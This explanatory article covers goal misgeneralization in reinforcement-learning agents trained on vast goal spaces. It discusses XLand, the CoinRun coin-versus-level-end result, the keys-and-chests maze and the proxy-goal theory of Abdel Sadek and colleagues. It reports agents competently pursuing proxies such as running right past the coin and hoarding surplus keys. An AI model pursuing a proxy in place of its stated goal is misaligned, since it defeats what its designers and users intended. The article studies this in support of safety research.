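# Goal-invariant shortcuts in agents trained on vast goal spaces

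## Agents that receive their goal as an input

A goal-invariant shortcut is a behaviour that an AI agent learns because it earns reward under all or nearly all of its training goals, and that the agent therefore carries out regardless of its current goal. The term applies to agents that receive their goal as an input and are trained on an enormous number of different goals. Their designers hope that with so many goals, the agent can succeed only by reading the goal and acting on it. Whether this works depends on what the goals have in common.

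### Policies with and without a goal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. A neural network usually computes these probabilities, and learning consists of many small changes to the network's weights.

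A policy of this plain kind does not take a goal as input. Its designers express the goal only through the reward, and if training succeeds, the goal ends up encoded somewhere in the weights. The resulting policy is specialized for that goal. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had to be trained separately for each game. In *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind named this as the limitation it wanted to overcome.

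A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input. It is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in situation s when the goal is g. One set of weights serves every goal, and changing g alone should change what the agent does. However, a network that ignores g and computes the same probabilities for every goal still fits the formula. A network may also use g in some situations and ignore it in others. This second case is the more important one because such an agent can appear perfectly obedient for a long time.

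An agent's goal space is the set of all goals that someone can give it. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) note in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that most earlier goal-conditioned agents worked in a single environment, where a goal was usually a position to reach or an observation to reproduce. The agents they trained had a far larger goal space.

### XLand and its goals

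XLand is a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds that Stooke and colleagues built at DeepMind. Each walled world has a floor of tiles at different heights, some connected by ramps, and movable objects in three colours (black, purple, yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid, slab). Up to three players move around, pick up objects and get in one another's way. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes in real time. At each step, a player earns a reward of 1 if its goal is true and 0 otherwise, so the best strategy is to make the goal true quickly and keep it true.

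In XLand, the policy receives a first-person picture, a few bodily readings such as whether the player is holding something, and the player's own goal. It does not receive the other players' goals or the reward. An agent that could observe its reward might ignore the goal and try things until the reward went up. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights, but during play the goal input is the agent's only information about what counts as success in the task.

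The goals have a small grammar. Its smallest unit is the atomic predicate, a statement about the physical state of the world that is either true or false. There are four relations:

- near(a, b) is true when a and b are at most a metre apart.
- on(a, b) is true when a player or object touches the top of a floor of a given colour.
- see(a, b) is true, for a player a, when b appears in its field of view, and for an object a when nothing blocks the line between the two.
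- hold(a, b) is true when a player is holding an object.

Every predicate also has a negation. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. One of the examples that Stooke and colleagues give comes out like this:

(hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)) or (near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

The player earns reward whenever either bracket is true. Formally, if φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when the j-th predicate of the i-th option holds in state s and 0 when it does not, the reward is

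r_g(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s).

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option holds. Familiar games fit this grammar. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not see(opponent, me). DeepMind describes the goal as text that the player receives, but the network receives it as a table of codes for the predicates and how they combine.

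In XLand, the four relations yield 212 atomic predicates before negation when applied to two players, nine of the objects and five floor colours. Stooke and colleagues count more than 10¹⁸ goals that have three options of three predicates each, drawn from a stock of 200 predicates. There are about 1.3 million ways to pick three predicates out of 200, so three such picks give about 2 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Stooke and colleagues also count more than 10³⁷ two-player games, each consisting of one goal for each player.

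By DeepMind's count, each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, so it met fewer than one in a trillion of the 10¹⁸ possible goals. No agent could store a separate response for each goal, and to do well on new ones it has to make some use of the individual predicates that make up a goal. But all of these goals combine the same four relations among the same few things, so their number doesn't show how differently an agent must behave from one goal to the next.

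### Shortcuts and goal misgeneralization

The training distribution is the range of tasks that training draws on and how often each kind comes up. An XLand task consists of a world, a game and the policies of the other players. Stooke and colleagues kept their test games and test worlds out of training, and rejected any training game that matched a test game, including those that matched only after colours were swapped. The test tasks were therefore new to the agent but similar in kind to its training tasks, because much the same generator produced both.

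"Off-distribution" is a stronger term, for goals or situations of a kind that training did not contain. For example, XLand contains slabs, but no predicate mentions them, so a request to stand near the purple slab would be off-distribution for these agents, if there were a way to encode it.

A shortcut is a rule that earns reward in training only because of some feature of training that may not hold elsewhere. Suppose the purple sphere was on the highest platform in every training world. "Climb as high as possible" would then earn about as much reward as "go to the purple sphere", and a learning algorithm guided only by reward could learn either rule. If the sphere were later placed in a ditch, climbing would no longer lead the agent to it.

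Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, off-distribution, something other than the goal that training rewarded. Competence distinguishes it from a loss of skill, such as an agent spinning on the spot in an unfamiliar world. An agent that climbs straight to the empty platform has kept its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. The same happened in CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been. Those agents had no goal input, so only the reward indicated that the coin was the goal. A goal-conditioned agent receives the correct goal as an input, so if it misgeneralizes, it has either misread the goal or failed to use it.

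### Does the goal steer the agent?

DeepMind built XLand to supply billions of varied tasks because it regarded their shortage as one of the main obstacles to agents that could adapt to new games. Training on so many goals also seems to protect against shortcuts, and a simple numerical argument suggests why.

When n goals are equally likely and each requires a different action, a policy that ignores the goal g earns the reward at most 1/n of the time, while a policy that reads g can earn it every time. With two goals, a policy that ignores g can be right half the time, and an algorithm might well get stuck there for a while. With a million goals, such a policy is almost never right. So the more the goals vary, the harder training pushes the network towards reading them, provided that the surroundings don't reveal the goal.

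Stooke and colleagues ran a test that bears on whether this worked. During training, the goal had never changed within an episode. For the test, they took 500 held-out tasks with single-predicate goals, made the episodes 50% longer, and switched the goal a third of the way through. They counted only the score after the switch, a period as long as a normal episode. The other players stood still. For comparison, they ran the same agent with its memory wiped at the switch, as though an episode with a fixed goal had just begun. The agent did almost exactly as well with its memory intact as with it wiped.

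Equal scores in the two conditions would be weak evidence on their own, since an agent that ignored its goal would also do equally well in both. They matter here because this agent does well in general. Its median score on the held-out tasks was 112% of a reference value that Stooke and colleagues computed from the best mixture of trained agents, and it is hard to see how a policy that ignored its goal could score that high when the goals so often conflict. For simple goals in familiar conditions, this is the best evidence that the goal input guides the agent's behavior.

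It is less clear how far this result carries over to other agents, because the network's design probably helped. The agent's memory module processes what the agent sees without access to the goal, and a separate module then uses the goal to pick out what is relevant from that memory. An old goal can therefore persist in few parts of the network, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is arguably responsible for how easily the agent switches. The comparison is also slightly complicated because the agent with the switched goal had already spent time in the world and could remember where things were, while the agent with the wiped memory could not. That advantage could mask a slight tendency to stick with the old goal.

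XLand dates from 2021, and DeepMind's later agents take their goals in ordinary language. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that follows instructions in words and images across many video games. It learned mostly from recordings of human play, and can go on to practise in unfamiliar worlds on tasks that Gemini sets and scores. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) introduced a model that generates interactive worlds in real time. DeepMind has said that worlds like these could train agents such as SIMA, according to Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

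The same toy case gives a reason to doubt all such training. The blind policy did badly there because each goal required a different action. When all n goals require the same action, a blind policy is always right, however large n is, and the reward does not train the network to use g. Many features of XLand are the same for every goal. For instance, each evaluation world contains all twelve objects, one for each combination of colour and shape, and the training worlds came from a similar procedure, so the agents had little or no experience of goals about absent objects.

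A shared regularity is a fact or useful behaviour common to all or nearly all training goals. A goal-invariant shortcut is learned behaviour that relies on a shared regularity and not on the stated goal. Stooke and colleagues observed their agents doing some things regardless of the goal, such as seeking out another player to see what it was doing. Adding more goals of the same kind does not remove the shortcut, since each new goal shares the regularity too. The goal-change test could not have exposed such a shortcut either, because in familiar conditions it does not lower the agent's score, whichever goal the agent has.

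## What varying the goal removes and what it leaves

An agent can earn reward without reading its goal by guessing the goal from its surroundings or by doing something that is rewarded under every goal. Varying the goal can remove only the first shortcut.

### Guessing the goal from the scene

A nuisance feature is a feature of the situation that does not define the goal but may correlate with it in training. For example, a simulated kitchen robot might get the goal "make tea" mostly in morning scenes and "wash up" mostly in evening scenes. The light in the window is then a nuisance feature, and a policy that chose its task from the light and ignored the goal input would earn most of the reward.

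Now let the designers draw the goal independently of the scene, from n equally likely goals that each require different behaviour. Write x for the nuisance features and h(x) for the goal that a policy guesses from them. The probability of a right guess is

Σₓ P(x) · P(g = h(x) | x).

Because goal and scene are independent, P(g = h(x) | x) is 1/n for every x, so the sum is also 1/n, whichever guessing rule h the policy uses. If some goals are more common than others, the best guess is always the most common one, and looking at the scene still doesn't help. Guessing the goal from the scene is therefore no better than ignoring the goal, and training corrects both in the same way.

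This result depends as much on the goal being independent of the scene as on the number of goals. If each of a million goals came with its own kind of scene, the scene would reveal the goal as reliably as the goal input does, and the network could learn to use either.

Drawing goals independently also leaves one kind of misleading link in place. Suppose the kettle stood to the left of the sink in every training kitchen. A policy could read "make tea", go to the left of the sink and earn the full reward. It would be using its goal, but it would have tied the goal to a place instead of an object. To break that link, the designers would have to vary the kettle's position across training kitchens.

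### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) broke such a link in CoinRun and found that agents had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin. They trained the agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, always with the coin at the end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers later put the coin in a random reachable place, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully on to the wall at the end.

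"Go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" would both explain this. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random, and measured how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced this error, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin must have had some influence on them.

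The 100,000 different layouts had not prevented the error, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. Moving the coin in 2% of them changes only 2,000 levels, and an agent that always runs right then loses at most 2% of the available reward. Small but consistent losses can evidently be enough to remove a shortcut.

These agents had no goal input, so they provide evidence only about varying the scene. Suppose the goal had varied, with a key placed at random in each level and set as the goal in half of the episodes. Running right regardless of the goal would then fail in most of the key episodes, but running right only when the goal was the coin would still earn full reward in the coin episodes. Training a goal-conditioned agent to avoid both shortcuts therefore requires random goals and random placement, and XLand had both.

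### What the reward cannot tell apart

Neither kind of randomness helps against a regularity that holds in every training task. Suppose every training task requires a tool from the shed. One policy always fetches the tool. Another works out from the goal whether it needs the tool, and fetches it if so. The two policies behave the same way in training and differ only when given a goal that doesn't require the tool, such as "wait by the door".

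To put this generally, let D be the set of all pairs (s, g) of a situation and a goal in which the regularity fails. Let π and π′ be two policies that choose the same actions everywhere outside D. If no training task ever leads into D, every possible training episode is equally likely under both policies. Their average returns J are then equal on each training goal:

J_g(π) = J_g(π′) for every training goal g.

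A learning algorithm that uses only episodes and rewards cannot distinguish the intended policy from a shortcut that earns the same reward throughout training. Adding more goals that share the regularity behind the shortcut doesn't help, because the two policies earn equal reward on those goals too. Which policy the network learns depends on other things, such as its starting weights and which policy is easier to learn.

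*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that captures the same idea. A level is a setting of all the environment's free parameters. The stated goal could be one of those parameters, and the true goal would then be "achieve whatever goal is stated". A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to similar behaviour in training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on that level can never penalise such a policy. In the shed example, every level is non-distinguishing for the proxy "always fetch the tool, then do the task".

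In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, varying the goal's location removed one link but left another in the same agent. They trained the agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so it could not use location as a shortcut. But the target was always both yellow and a line, so nothing in training showed which of the two mattered. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. If the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines, including a few red lines in training would probably have helped, but further randomizing the placement would not.

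### A tool that most tasks need

Few regularities hold for every goal. More often, a behaviour helps with most goals and wastes time on the rest, so a policy that uses the goal gets more reward than one that ignores it. The size of this difference is easy to calculate.

Suppose fetching a tool takes 1 step and saves 10 steps in 60% of tasks and none in the other 40%. Compared with never fetching, always fetching saves an average of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 steps per task, and fetching only when it helps saves 0.6 × (10 − 1) = 5.4. The only pressure against always fetching is the difference of 0.4 steps per task.

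In general, if fetching costs c steps and saves b steps in a share p of tasks, always fetching gains pb − c and fetching when needed gains p(b − c). The difference is

(1 − p) · c,

which is the share of tasks where the tool is useless times the cost of fetching it. The number of goals does not appear in this formula. The pressure is 0.4 steps with ten goals, and still 0.4 steps with a billion, as long as 60% of tasks need the tool. The size of the saving has dropped out as well. It determines whether the habit is worth having at all, but has no effect on the pressure to refine it.

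| Tasks that need the tool | Cost of fetching | Gain from always fetching | Gain from fetching when needed | Pressure against the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 step | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1 step | 8.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1 step | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 steps | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 steps | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 8 steps | −2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The pressure to drop a behaviour is exactly zero if the behaviour helps with every goal or does no harm when it doesn't help. Otherwise there is some pressure, and enough training with a good enough learning algorithm should eventually remove the behaviour, though real training may stop well before then.

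Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that stops early, at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels on which a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall clearly short on the true goal. They prove that if α ≤ ε, training may end at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses at most 1 on each of the levels counted in α and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. The theorem doesn't show how likely this outcome is, because it makes no assumption about which policies a network learns most easily.

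Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to search a maze for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 100%. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a more complex maze where the agent uses keys to open chests, but 1% was enough in a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Training for much longer made the agent in the dish maze slightly more robust. Training methods that seek out levels where the shortcut fails needed fewer of them.

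The 2% that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares above zero, so the threshold in CoinRun is unknown. In one of their maze experiments, the cheese could be anywhere within a region in the upper right corner, and they trained agents with regions of different sizes. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy.

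In all of these experiments, an agent that follows the shortcut in the wrong level can lose most or all of its reward. A habit like fetching the tool loses it less. Learning algorithms usually count later rewards for slightly less. Langosco and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a wasted step reduces the reward for finishing a task by 0.1%. Wasting a step in 40% of tasks reduces the average reward by 0.04%, whereas running right in CoinRun with 2% of the coins moved could reduce it by 2%. Rewards also vary a great deal between episodes for other reasons, so a difference as small as 0.04% may be very hard for the algorithm to detect.

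More goals could even slow the correction down. With ten goals, a network can store which six need the tool. With a billion, it has to learn a rule that predicts this from the wording of the goal. If the rule is complicated, the network may approximate it by always fetching the tool, which already captures 5 of the 5.4 steps. But a network trained on a billion goals has to understand them fairly well, so it may learn the rule with little extra training. None of the experiments above shows which effect is larger.

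### How a billion goals can offer little variety

A few parts can produce a huge number of goals. If a simulated house contains 1,000 movable objects, there are 499,500 goals of the form "put a next to b". Each requires the agent to pick something up, unless the two objects are already together. Doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of goals, and the new goals have the same requirement. XLand's 10¹⁸ goals come from four relations in much the same way, and Stooke and colleagues deliberately kept the controls and physics the same across all tasks.

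A single goal of a different kind, such as "touch nothing", would break the regularity in this house. But if the designers drew all goals equally often, it would come up in about one task in half a million, so training would only very weakly discourage picking things up by default. The share of training spent on tasks where a given habit fails, and how much the habit hurts performance there, measure variety better than the number of goals does. Both have to be worked out separately for each habit.

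Research on classifiers deals more exactly with the related question of how many training environments it takes to rule out misleading features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training method for ruling them out. The method uses data from several environments, with each example marked with the environment it came from, and looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in all of them. The idea is that a misleading feature, such as the background of a photograph, will predict the label well in one environment and badly in another, so no single way of using it can be best everywhere.

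*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when invariant risk minimization works. In its model, each example has a label, invariant features whose link with the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features whose link with the label changes between environments. Let dₑ be the number of environmental features and E the number of training environments. If the observations are a linear function of the features, the method succeeds when E > dₑ, under mild conditions that exclude special cases. If E ≤ dₑ and the environments differ in linearly independent ways, some classifier that uses environmental features passes the method's test for invariance and makes fewer training errors than the intended classifier, which uses only invariant features.

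The reason is that a rule combining dₑ environmental features has dₑ weights to choose, and each environment imposes one condition on them. Suppose two environmental features have equal amounts of noise. In environment A, the first predicts the label with strength 1 and the second with strength 0, and in environment B the strengths are swapped. Neither feature is reliable alone, but their sum has strength 1 in both environments, so it looks invariant.

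A third environment in which both strengths are −1 would show that the sum is misleading. But even a million further environments would not show this if the two strengths added up to 1 in every one, as 0.5 and 0.5 do, or 0.3 and 0.7. The mild conditions exclude these special cases, but they may not be so unusual when the environments come from a generator with a few fixed parts.

The outlook is worse if the observations can be any function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the desired one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, yet relies on the misleading features in almost any environment that differs enough from the training environments. To prevent this, the training environments would have to roughly cover the space of possible environments, and ordinary training should then do just as well.

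The original theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires a number of environments that grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the learned representation, but two were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines a simple problem with two input bits, where two environments determine exactly which predictors are invariant. One version of the method still fails on this problem because its test for invariance is too loose. The number of environments is therefore a poor guide to whether they identify the invariant predictors, since two well-chosen ones can do so when a million similar ones cannot.

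These results carry over to goal-conditioned agents only by analogy, because ordinary reinforcement learning averages reward over tasks and does not search for invariant features. Searching for them also has a more basic limit, since the method relies on whatever stays the same across the training environments. It would keep a shared regularity that misleads only outside training, however many training environments were used.

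### The argument that variety leaves only the intended goal

Thane Ruthenis argues for nearly the opposite conclusion in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A wrapper-mind is an agent that puts all of its thinking at the service of one fixed goal. Ruthenis argues that an agent can get by on rules of thumb in a simple environment, but that no set of rules will be enough if training jumps between many very different environments, including some that are entirely new to the agent. Pursuing anything other than what training rewards will lower the agent's reward in at least one environment, and training will correct it. Ruthenis concludes that only explicitly pursuing what training rewards avoids this correction.

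Ruthenis also argues that some environments will give the agent barely enough resources to succeed, so spending anything on another aim means failure. Training should therefore remove other aims altogether, and it should act most strongly against the most distracting ones.

In an exchange below the post, Ruthenis gives the example of a boat race in which the agent sometimes has to race in space, sometimes has to design the fastest boat, and sometimes has to train the pilot. Steering skills and a liking for water are useless in some of these tasks, which have only "win the race" in common. For a goal-conditioned agent, R would be "achieve the stated goal", and enough variety of this kind ought to remove every goal-invariant shortcut.

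This reasoning is sound for any shortcut that fails somewhere in training and noticeably hurts the agent's performance when it does. People disagree about whether training can contain such a failure for every shortcut. One commenter objects that the argument is close to a tautology. If an agent pursues something other than R, a defender can always reply that its environments weren't diverse enough, so the argument predicts little about any actual training run. Ruthenis accepts that real training will have too little variety to single out winning, and that it will also reinforce things that merely tend to lead to winning.

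Ruthenis nevertheless maintains that training has to come close to the ideal to produce a generally intelligent agent. He argues that only highly varied and demanding tasks force an agent to invent new strategies, and that these tasks also tie the strategies to the intended goal. The commenter replies that the ability to handle new situations is useful for almost any goal, so an agent could acquire it while pursuing a different one. This reply seems stronger for regularities that the tasks share, because a task can be difficult and new and still have the same useful first step as all the others.

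How well Ruthenis's argument works thus depends on how much a default hurts performance. If fetching the tool takes 8 steps, always fetching is worse than never fetching, and training should remove the habit quickly. Scarcity can have a similar effect even when a habit takes few steps. Suppose fetching takes 1 step, and one in ten of the tasks that don't need the tool has a deadline with no step to spare. An agent that always fetches then fails 4% of all tasks. That is twice the share of moved coins that made a large difference in CoinRun, but less than the 10% that two of the mazes required.

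Even a habit that reduces reward can survive if it keeps the agent away from the experiences that would correct it. The commenter imagines a chess program that has learned to protect its king and is then offered a new reward for sending the king out alone. The program never makes such a move, so it never receives the reward and never learns to pursue it. Varying the tasks doesn't help if the agent's behaviour keeps it from encountering the rewards they offer.

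Ruthenis describes a racing boat that happens to learn to drive in a circle before each race. The circle wastes a little time, but the boat still wins sometimes, and each win reinforces the circle together with the racing, so the boat never unlearns it. Ruthenis expects the circles to get shorter and interfere less with winning. But a smaller circle wastes less time, so the pressure to shrink it further weakens. Training of this kind could end just as easily with a very small circle as with none.

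Training does not penalize a default that helps with every training goal. An agent that explicitly pursued its stated goal would fetch the tool in every task that needed it, and an agent that fetched out of habit would do the same. Another reply to the post makes a similar point about the network's internals. A rule such as "if there is a circle ahead, move right" can fit everything that training rewards without representing the reward. To tell the two agents apart, the designers would have to include tasks in which the tool is useless and fetching it lowers the reward, and they would first have to notice that they had no such tasks.

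## Useful steps that many goals share

An agent can finish training with a habit of collecting tools it has no use for, even though a tool is worth fetching only for what the agent can do with it. This is partly because of how reinforcement learning credits the early steps towards a reward.

### How a means comes to look valuable

Many learning algorithms, including the one that trained the CoinRun agents, have two parts. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates V(s), the total reward that the agent can expect from situation s onwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. After each action, the algorithm checks whether the agent's prospects have improved. In the simplest version, it calculates

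δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the new situation and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If δ is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely in future. If δ is negative, it makes the action less likely.

Suppose a key opens a chest that gives a reward of 1, and the chest is usually about 20 steps away from the key. With γ = 0.999, holding the key is worth about 0.98. Suppose also that the agent's expected reward before it finds the key is only 0.6, because it sometimes fails to find one. Picking up the key then gives δ ≈ 0 + 0.98 − 0.6 = 0.38, so training reinforces picking it up even though the key itself gives no reward.

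Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare the critic's estimates to what psychologists call secondary reward in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. If an animal finds something rewarding only because it predicts food, the effect fades when food stops following it. Similarly, if keys stop leading to chests during training, the critic's estimate for holding a key falls. But the agents' weights were fixed in the CoinRun tests, and an agent with fixed weights can keep collecting useless keys indefinitely.

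When an agent has many goals, the critic can also take the goal as input and estimate V(s, g). A perfect critic would value the key only under goals that need one. But if having a key raises the expected reward under nearly every training goal, a critic that adds the same value for a key under every goal will be almost right. It will then value picking up keys whatever the goal, and only training on the few goals that don't need a key can correct the estimate.

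In CoinRun, the critic tied its estimates to the end of the level, where the reward always arrived, rather than to the coin that delivered it. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported the CoinRun result in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and examined the critic in a later version of the paper. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

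The agent's behavior did not always match the critic's estimates. In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight on. The critic influences the actor only during training. A high estimate for holding a key would therefore make it likely that the agent habitually collects keys, but wouldn't prove it.

### Keys and chests

In another experiment, Koch and colleagues found such a habit directly. They adapted a maze game in which the agent picks up keys by reaching them. The keys appear in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys.

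The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Each key opens only one chest. In training, the keys always ran out first, so every key let the agent open another chest. In a test level with four chests and eight keys, the agent can use only four of the keys. Training never included spare keys, so it gave the agent no evidence that they are useless.

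In the test levels, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were surplus. Koch and colleagues report this as an observation, without counting the surplus keys collected or measuring how often it happened. The average reward was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels, but this comparison doesn't show how much the surplus keys reduced it, since the agent may also have had trouble with levels where chests were scarce.

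Taking a few extra keys reduces the agent's reward only slightly. If it delays the last chest by 30 steps, the discounted reward for that chest falls by about 3%. But occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display, which it can't collect or use, while chests stayed closed. The agent was evidently responding to the sight of keys, even when this meant losing the chest rewards that had made keys valuable.

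Collecting keys could not have fully replaced opening chests, because an agent that collected every key and opened nothing would have earned no reward in training. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the training levels therefore distinguish pure key collecting from the true goal. Koch and colleagues accordingly say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Training left open only how much the agent should value keys once it had enough of them.

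They suggest that the agent favoured keys partly because key pickups are more frequent than rewards. An inexperienced agent wandering through the maze can pick up a key at any time, but can open a chest only if it already has a key. More generally, they expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when the substitute is simpler or comes up more often than the true goal, or when the reward is hard to predict without it. They think a larger network may be less prone to this where the reward is hard to predict, because it can model the reward better.

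This agent had a single goal and no goal input. The experiment shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but not how training on a vast goal space would affect that habit.

### What the XLand agents did under many goals

Stooke and colleagues trained agents on a vast goal space and noticed several behaviours that seemed generally useful rather than tailored to the task at hand. The agents experimented until they recognised success. Whatever their goal, they also sought out other players to find out what state those players were in. They tagged players holding an object that mattered to the agents' own goal, regardless of what those players intended. Tagging removes a player from the world for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position.

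Stooke and colleagues describe these observations as qualitative and give no frequencies, so it isn't clear how often an agent sought out another player under a goal that made this pointless. Their phrase "irrespective of its goal" could also refer to the other player's goal rather than the agent's own, which would make it weaker evidence for a goal-invariant shortcut.

Tagging depends on the agent's goal, because the goal determines which objects matter, but the agent tags whoever is holding those objects, whatever that player intends. This delays the agent's own success when, for example, another player is carrying the purple sphere to the place where the agent wants it. Tagging usually helps in competitive games, so the agent could learn the exception only from cooperative games, and it would have to infer the other player's intention from that player's movements.

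Stooke and colleagues suspected that agents would learn to stay out of another player's way when their own goal allowed it, and built a simple game to measure this tendency to avoid conflict. One agent can earn reward by putting either of two spheres on a certain floor, while the other agent wants one of those spheres on a different floor. Both spheres are equally far from the first agent's target floor, so its only reason to prefer one is that the other agent doesn't want it.

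The researchers saved 13 checkpoints, or copies of the agent, from successive points in the last generation's training. They ran all 169 pairings, including each checkpoint against itself, in 1,000 worlds each. When an agent played a copy of itself, later checkpoints avoided conflict more often than earlier ones, and their scores held steady. On average, avoiding conflict did not necessarily raise the return in this game.

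The checkpoints had never trained against one another, and Stooke and colleagues attribute the change to the mix of training tasks. That is plausible, since avoiding conflict could help in many other games. The reward in this game would neither reinforce nor discourage a habit that doesn't affect the score. The earliest checkpoint did not avoid conflict, and its scores fell as its opponents became more experienced. This could mean that avoiding conflict protects an agent against strong opponents, but a weaker player would probably lose to them anyway.

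The conflict test covers a great many episodes but only one game, so it can't show that the agents avoid conflict under every goal. Part of the trend may also come from agents getting better at observing the other player. An agent doesn't see the other player's goal, so to avoid a conflict deliberately it has to notice which sphere that player is after.

Stooke and colleagues also ran the same pairings on a version of Chicken, a standard game theory problem in which each side can cooperate or try to dominate. Over the course of training, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate checkpoints from very early in training, so any default here depends on who the other player is.

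Stooke and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity over 30,000 episodes of held-out tasks and found that they could clearly read from the memory module whether the agent was holding something. This information was still present after the network had combined memory with the goal, so the agent probably uses it to choose actions or to estimate value. But many goals include holding something, and the agent receives a signal for it as an input, so any competent agent would keep track of it. The measurement doesn't show that the agent values holding things for its own sake.

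In one reported episode, the critic's estimates clearly depended on the goal. The goal had three options. The agent first carried a black pyramid toward the orange floor, and putting it there would have satisfied one of them. After about two and a half seconds, the agent saw a yellow sphere. Another option was to put the pyramid near a yellow sphere, and the critic's estimate for that option jumped. The agent changed course and took the pyramid to the sphere.

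This is a single episode, but the method could also test whether the critic values a step such as picking up an object under every goal. The researchers would give the agent a goal that requires no objects, wait for it to pick one up, and see whether the critic's estimate rises.

### Why a limited agent may need such preferences

A means can come to look valuable to an agent as a side effect of learning, but Singh and colleagues found that valuing a means can also make an agent more successful. They looked for the reward that would make an agent do best on an outside measure of success, which they call fitness. The best reward was not always the one that matched fitness most directly.

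The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with barriers and two boxes. The boxes are in two of the four corners, which gives six possible worlds. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the food is available for one step and then escapes, so the agent has to eat at once. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals over a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

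Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether the boxes were open, closed or just opened. They tested each one by having the agent learn from scratch with it in randomly chosen worlds. The table compares the best of these reward functions with the best one that depended only on eating.

| Situation | Best reward | Best reward based only on eating |
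|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes, although only eating counts towards fitness. Agents with this reward function ate more over their lifetimes than agents rewarded only for eating.

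In a second version of the experiment, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward again favoured opening boxes, this time by reducing the penalty for hunger when a box had just opened. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and was ready when the food appeared. It kept using both boxes, which usually yields more food. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

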